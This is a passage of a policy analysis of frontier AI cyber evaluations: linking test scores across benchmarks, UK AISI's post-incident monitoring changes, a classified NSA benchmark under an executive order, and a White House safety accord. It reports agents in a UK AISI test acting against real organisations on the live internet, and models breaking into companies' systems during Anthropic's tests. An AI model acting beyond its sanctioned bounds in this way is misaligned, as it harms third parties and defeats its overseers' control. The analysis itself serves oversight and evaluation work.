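Evaluators can also keep their tasks secret to limit contamination. The United States goes furthest, with a classified government benchmark. Irregular also keeps a set of attack scenarios private. Its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that models had mostly saturated the company's separate tasks, including the hard ones, but that no model it had tested could solve any of the scenarios.

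Zero Energy showed that keeping a test private does not stop improving models from outgrowing it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario is unsolved because it is difficult or because it is broken. At least one other institute should be able to inspect a private test, which would also let the two institutes compare results on it.

### Linking the old test to the new one

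The most promising way to keep a series going is to have several models take both tests. School examiners do something similar when they use pupils or questions that two exams have in common to put the results on one scale. The combined scale in the Kimi K3 assessment rests on a related idea from exam research, item response theory. In simplified form, the chance p that a model solves a task satisfies

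log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = (ability of the model − difficulty of the task) / 400

Suppose that all the tasks within each test are equally hard, and that three invented models get these results:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9% |
| B | 91% | 50% |
| C | Not tested | 91% |

Model A's odds of success fall from 1 on the old test to about 0.1 on the new one, so the new test is 400 points harder. Model B's odds fall from about 10 to 1, which is also a 400-point difference. Model C never took the old test, but it is 400 points better than B on the new one. It should therefore score about 99% on the old test, only eight percentage points more than B.

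The method requires models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on both tests. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and the Astra models always succeeded. These results place the range's difficulty somewhere between the models' abilities, which is too imprecise to estimate how much its difficulty differs from that of The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute has built several harder ranges since April, so it may be able to link the two tests through ranges of intermediate difficulty.

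The models used to connect the tests also have to remain available. Companies can withdraw closed models, but an institute can keep a copy of an open-weight one. Kimi K3 would be a convenient choice for The Last Ones, but it would probably fail every run on Zero Energy.

Linking also assumes that both tests measure much the same ability. If model A's scores implied that the new test was 400 points harder and model B's implied 800, B might have seen solutions to the old test, or the new one might require a skill that B lacks. Evaluators who link the tests with only one model won't notice such problems, and using more models makes them easier to spot.

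Of the three remedies, linking helps most with comparing models over time, and it also works with private tasks and real systems. But it requires planning, because an evaluator has to run the new test on some older models before the old test saturates completely.

### New conditions after the July incident

The same test can produce a different score if the evaluator changes the conditions. UK AISI had good reason to change conditions after discovering, on 28 July 2026, that agents in one cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, which involved several models. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

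UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute's monitoring wasn't designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. After the incident, UK AISI moved to tighten internet access, introduce real-time monitoring and revise its methods. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

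These changes make testing safer, but they complicate comparisons with earlier results. An agent without internet access can't look up solutions, and it also loses useful documentation and tools. Losing access to solutions could matter a lot on a public CTF collection. If a range has no published solution, the missing documentation and tools probably matter more.

None of the three models had internet access, so the Astra models' success on Zero Energy is more impressive than the same result with access would have been. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to compare with earlier results, because it might have done better with access. Comparing the three models with each other is more reliable, because they all had the same restriction.

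Monitoring also complicates scoring. If a monitor stops an agent that has gone out of bounds, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the run as a failure. Excluding such runs could make the model look better or worse, because they may be the ones in which the agent was most persistent. Evaluators should at least publish how many runs the monitor stopped and why. New instructions about what agents may do can also change the score by making an agent more cautious without changing its ability.

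UK AISI could measure the effect by running an older model on the same range under both sets of conditions. It could give the model a saved collection of documentation and tools, which would be safer than open internet access. Ten runs wouldn't be enough. It would need nearly a hundred under each set of conditions to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40%.

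## The classified United States benchmark for cyber capabilities

The United States government has a test of hacking ability whose tasks, metrics and threshold are all secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models have reached the threshold. Officials could use the test to rank models consistently, but everyone else has nothing to compare their own results with. UK AISI and Irregular also keep some of their tests private, but they publish how they ran them and how well each model did.

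### What the order requires

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access.

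The three departments are the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department acting through NIST.

The process has to include a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define the term in any other way, so its meaning depends entirely on the classified test. Besides a fixed set of tasks, the phrase "benchmarking process" could also cover cyber ranges or assessments by experts. The threshold concerns capability, so a developer shouldn't be able to avoid the label by showing that its safeguards make the model refuse harmful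 requests.

The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. NIST advises on the design of the process but isn't among those consulted on the final decision.

It's less clear who sets the threshold. The order gives that job to the three departments, then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien read the order as having the director decide which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director sets the threshold and applies it.

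Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and the public may get it later. For example, if those partners received a model on 1 October and the public on 31 October, officials could have started testing on 1 September.

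A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that his adviser David Sacks welcomed the change to 30 days because developers could take part without delaying releases.

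The public argument was therefore mostly about release schedules, although the length of the window also limits how thorough a test can be. Thirty days is generous by current standards, since testers sometimes get less than a week, but the government also wants to use the models for defence during that time. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

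The order rules out mandatory licensing, but developers have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, observed that the NSA can label a model whether or not its developer cooperates. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore not feel free to refuse a request for access.

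### From the August deadline to the November refusal

The 60 days ended on 1 August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported two days later that the tests were final, but that the official had given no details of the metrics or how the government would report results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House also didn't disclose when companies would start using the framework.

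Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judges that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

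On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of 30 records, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the office refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government's stated grounds for withholding include an exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the August description of the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the description may have been wrong.

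Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered more than a month before the framework was finished. The government's letter doesn't name any covered models.

### The case for secrecy

If developers never see the tasks, they can't train on them, by accident or on purpose. A high score would then not raise the doubt that surrounds GPT-6 Astra's result on the public ExploitBench, where the model may have relied on memory. This requires the NSA to run the model on computers it controls, because tasks sent to the developer's servers could end up in the developer's records.

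A published test could also help attackers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The tasks themselves could be dangerous if they include working attacks on software still in use.

The NSA can also draw on intelligence. It may know which techniques foreign states use and which steps still take them the most time, and it could test models on those. Google DeepMind's researchers could only estimate such bottlenecks. The NSA's test could therefore measure the danger to national security better than any public benchmark, though outsiders cannot verify this.

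These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but weak reasons to keep everything else secret. An attacker gains very little from knowing the token budget, the number of attempts or the scoring rule. The NSA could follow Canada's guidance and describe in general terms how it created and checked the tasks. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, because a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it.

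### The case against

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so outsiders cannot catch errors. Even careful evaluators make mistakes, as the 2025 joint test and Zero Energy showed, but the testers published those mistakes and readers could take them into account. A similar mistake in the NSA's test could keep a dangerous model below the threshold without anyone noticing.

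Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to align their own tests with the government's. Brianna Rosen of IAPS notes that the order doesn't clarify which factors will decide whether a model is covered. A company that wants to predict whether its next model will be covered has to guess or ask the government, which may not give a useful answer.

The order provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so how much a developer learns depends on the officials. They could tell a developer its model's score, explain which skills put the model over the threshold, or give results to outside researchers. But they don't have to do any of this, and under the order's final section nobody can enforce the order in court. Hickok points out that even if officials share a result, a developer's employees may not be allowed to see it without a security clearance.

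Other critics worry about unequal treatment. Allen argues that the administration has a history of making companies compete for favourable treatment. No public evidence shows that it has done so with the classified test, but published criteria would make this easier to check. Hickok contrasts the process with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records.

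CAISI might have provided a public check from inside the government, but Hickok cites reports from June that the administration had asked it to stop publishing its model assessments. It did publish the Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI in July, but that model is Chinese. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

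### Independent assessors

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to catch errors while keeping the tests classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

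Such assessors would probably find many technical faults, such as broken machines or tasks that no model could solve. But they would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, whose test they would be checking. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable. Time could still be short if the assessors had to finish within the 30-day window.

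Bearman suggests a broader arrangement, in which the government would set standards for access to models and let qualified third parties run rigorous evaluations. This would spread the work, which may be growing too fast for government evaluators to handle alone. It could bring in firms such as Irregular, which have a lot of experience but also work for the companies whose models they would test.

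### What a secret score makes comparable

A single test could let government officials rank models from different developers, if the NSA gives every model the same tasks, tools and token budget. The companies' public results often don't allow this comparison, because most pairs of member companies in the Frontier Model Forum's table share no public benchmark. The NSA can also download open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and test them without the developer's permission.

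The ranking would still have gaps, because developers of closed models can decline to provide early access and, as O'Brien points out, companies may keep their most capable models for internal use. The NSA will also have to replace tasks as they become too easy for newer models, and make the new scores comparable with the old ones.

The public would learn far less than officials, even if the government announced every designation. Suppose that the threshold is 60% and that four invented models get these results:

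| Model | Score on the classified test | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Covered |
| B | 62% | Covered |
| C | 58% | Not covered |
| D | Not tested | None |

Models B and C get different labels although their scores are only four points apart. With 50 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance could easily have reversed the result. Models A and B get the same label although A is much stronger. Model D could be the strongest. If the NSA raised the threshold to 70%, a new model that scored 65% would not be covered, even though the weaker model B was.

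A developer that knows the labels of its own models can work out a little more. Suppose that a company's last three models scored 40%, 60% and 80% on its internal test, and that the NSA designated only the last. The threshold then corresponds to a score between 60% and 80% on the company's test, as long as both tests measure much the same ability. A competitor with a different test would get a different range. If the labels were classified, the two companies couldn't publish their ranges to compare them.

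The order's provisions on sharing don't mention other governments. American officials might show results to British intelligence, but probably not to all ten members of the International Network. Hickok expects very few other countries to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Foreign governments would also find it hard to settle disagreements. If the NSA designated a model that UK AISI had found unremarkable, outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA had used harder tasks, a larger token budget or a lower threshold.

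The government could give outsiders a shared point of comparison without revealing the classified tasks. It could run each covered model on a public benchmark under published conditions and release the scores. It could also publish old tasks once they are saturated and no longer dangerous.

### The White House accord and its minimum standards

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed a separate, voluntary accord with the administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

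The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

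There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

These minimum standards barely cover cyber evaluation. The controls are meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They address what a model does without permission, whereas the classified test measures what it can do. A model's hacking ability doesn't determine whether it stays within its instructions. The concern is real, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

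The roadmaps may be more relevant to evaluation standards. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This could let the Forum propose common tests. But the signatories SpaceX and Nvidia aren't members of the Forum, and its members Amazon and Microsoft aren't signatories.

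Because the standards are internal, each company can also write its own, and the six standards may differ as much as the companies' cyber thresholds do. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its own standard, but can't make that standard match another company's.

### Authority and consensus

Under Executive Order 14409, officials choose the test and the threshold, and the label applies even if the developer disagrees. The parties to a consensus standard instead negotiate its text and adopt it if they find it acceptable.

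A government can set a standard faster by authority than by seeking agreement. Two months after the order, the White House announced that its tests were final, while NIST's January draft on automated benchmarks was apparently still not final in early December. Officials can also choose a single threshold without first getting six companies to agree on what "meaningful" uplift is.

The administration consulted the industry, but a company that comments on a draft can't necessarily block it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions, with "broad stakeholder input". Neither the consultation nor these statements commit the companies to using the government's threshold in their own frameworks.

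A consensus standard usually takes longer to write and is often vaguer, but people who had no part in writing it can still read and use it. An institute in Kenya or South Korea can follow the International Network's guidance today, but it can't adopt the NSA's test unless the American government shares it.

A standard set by executive order may not last either. Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office in January 2025. A future president could rescind Executive Order 14409, and nobody outside the government would know enough about the classified test to continue it.
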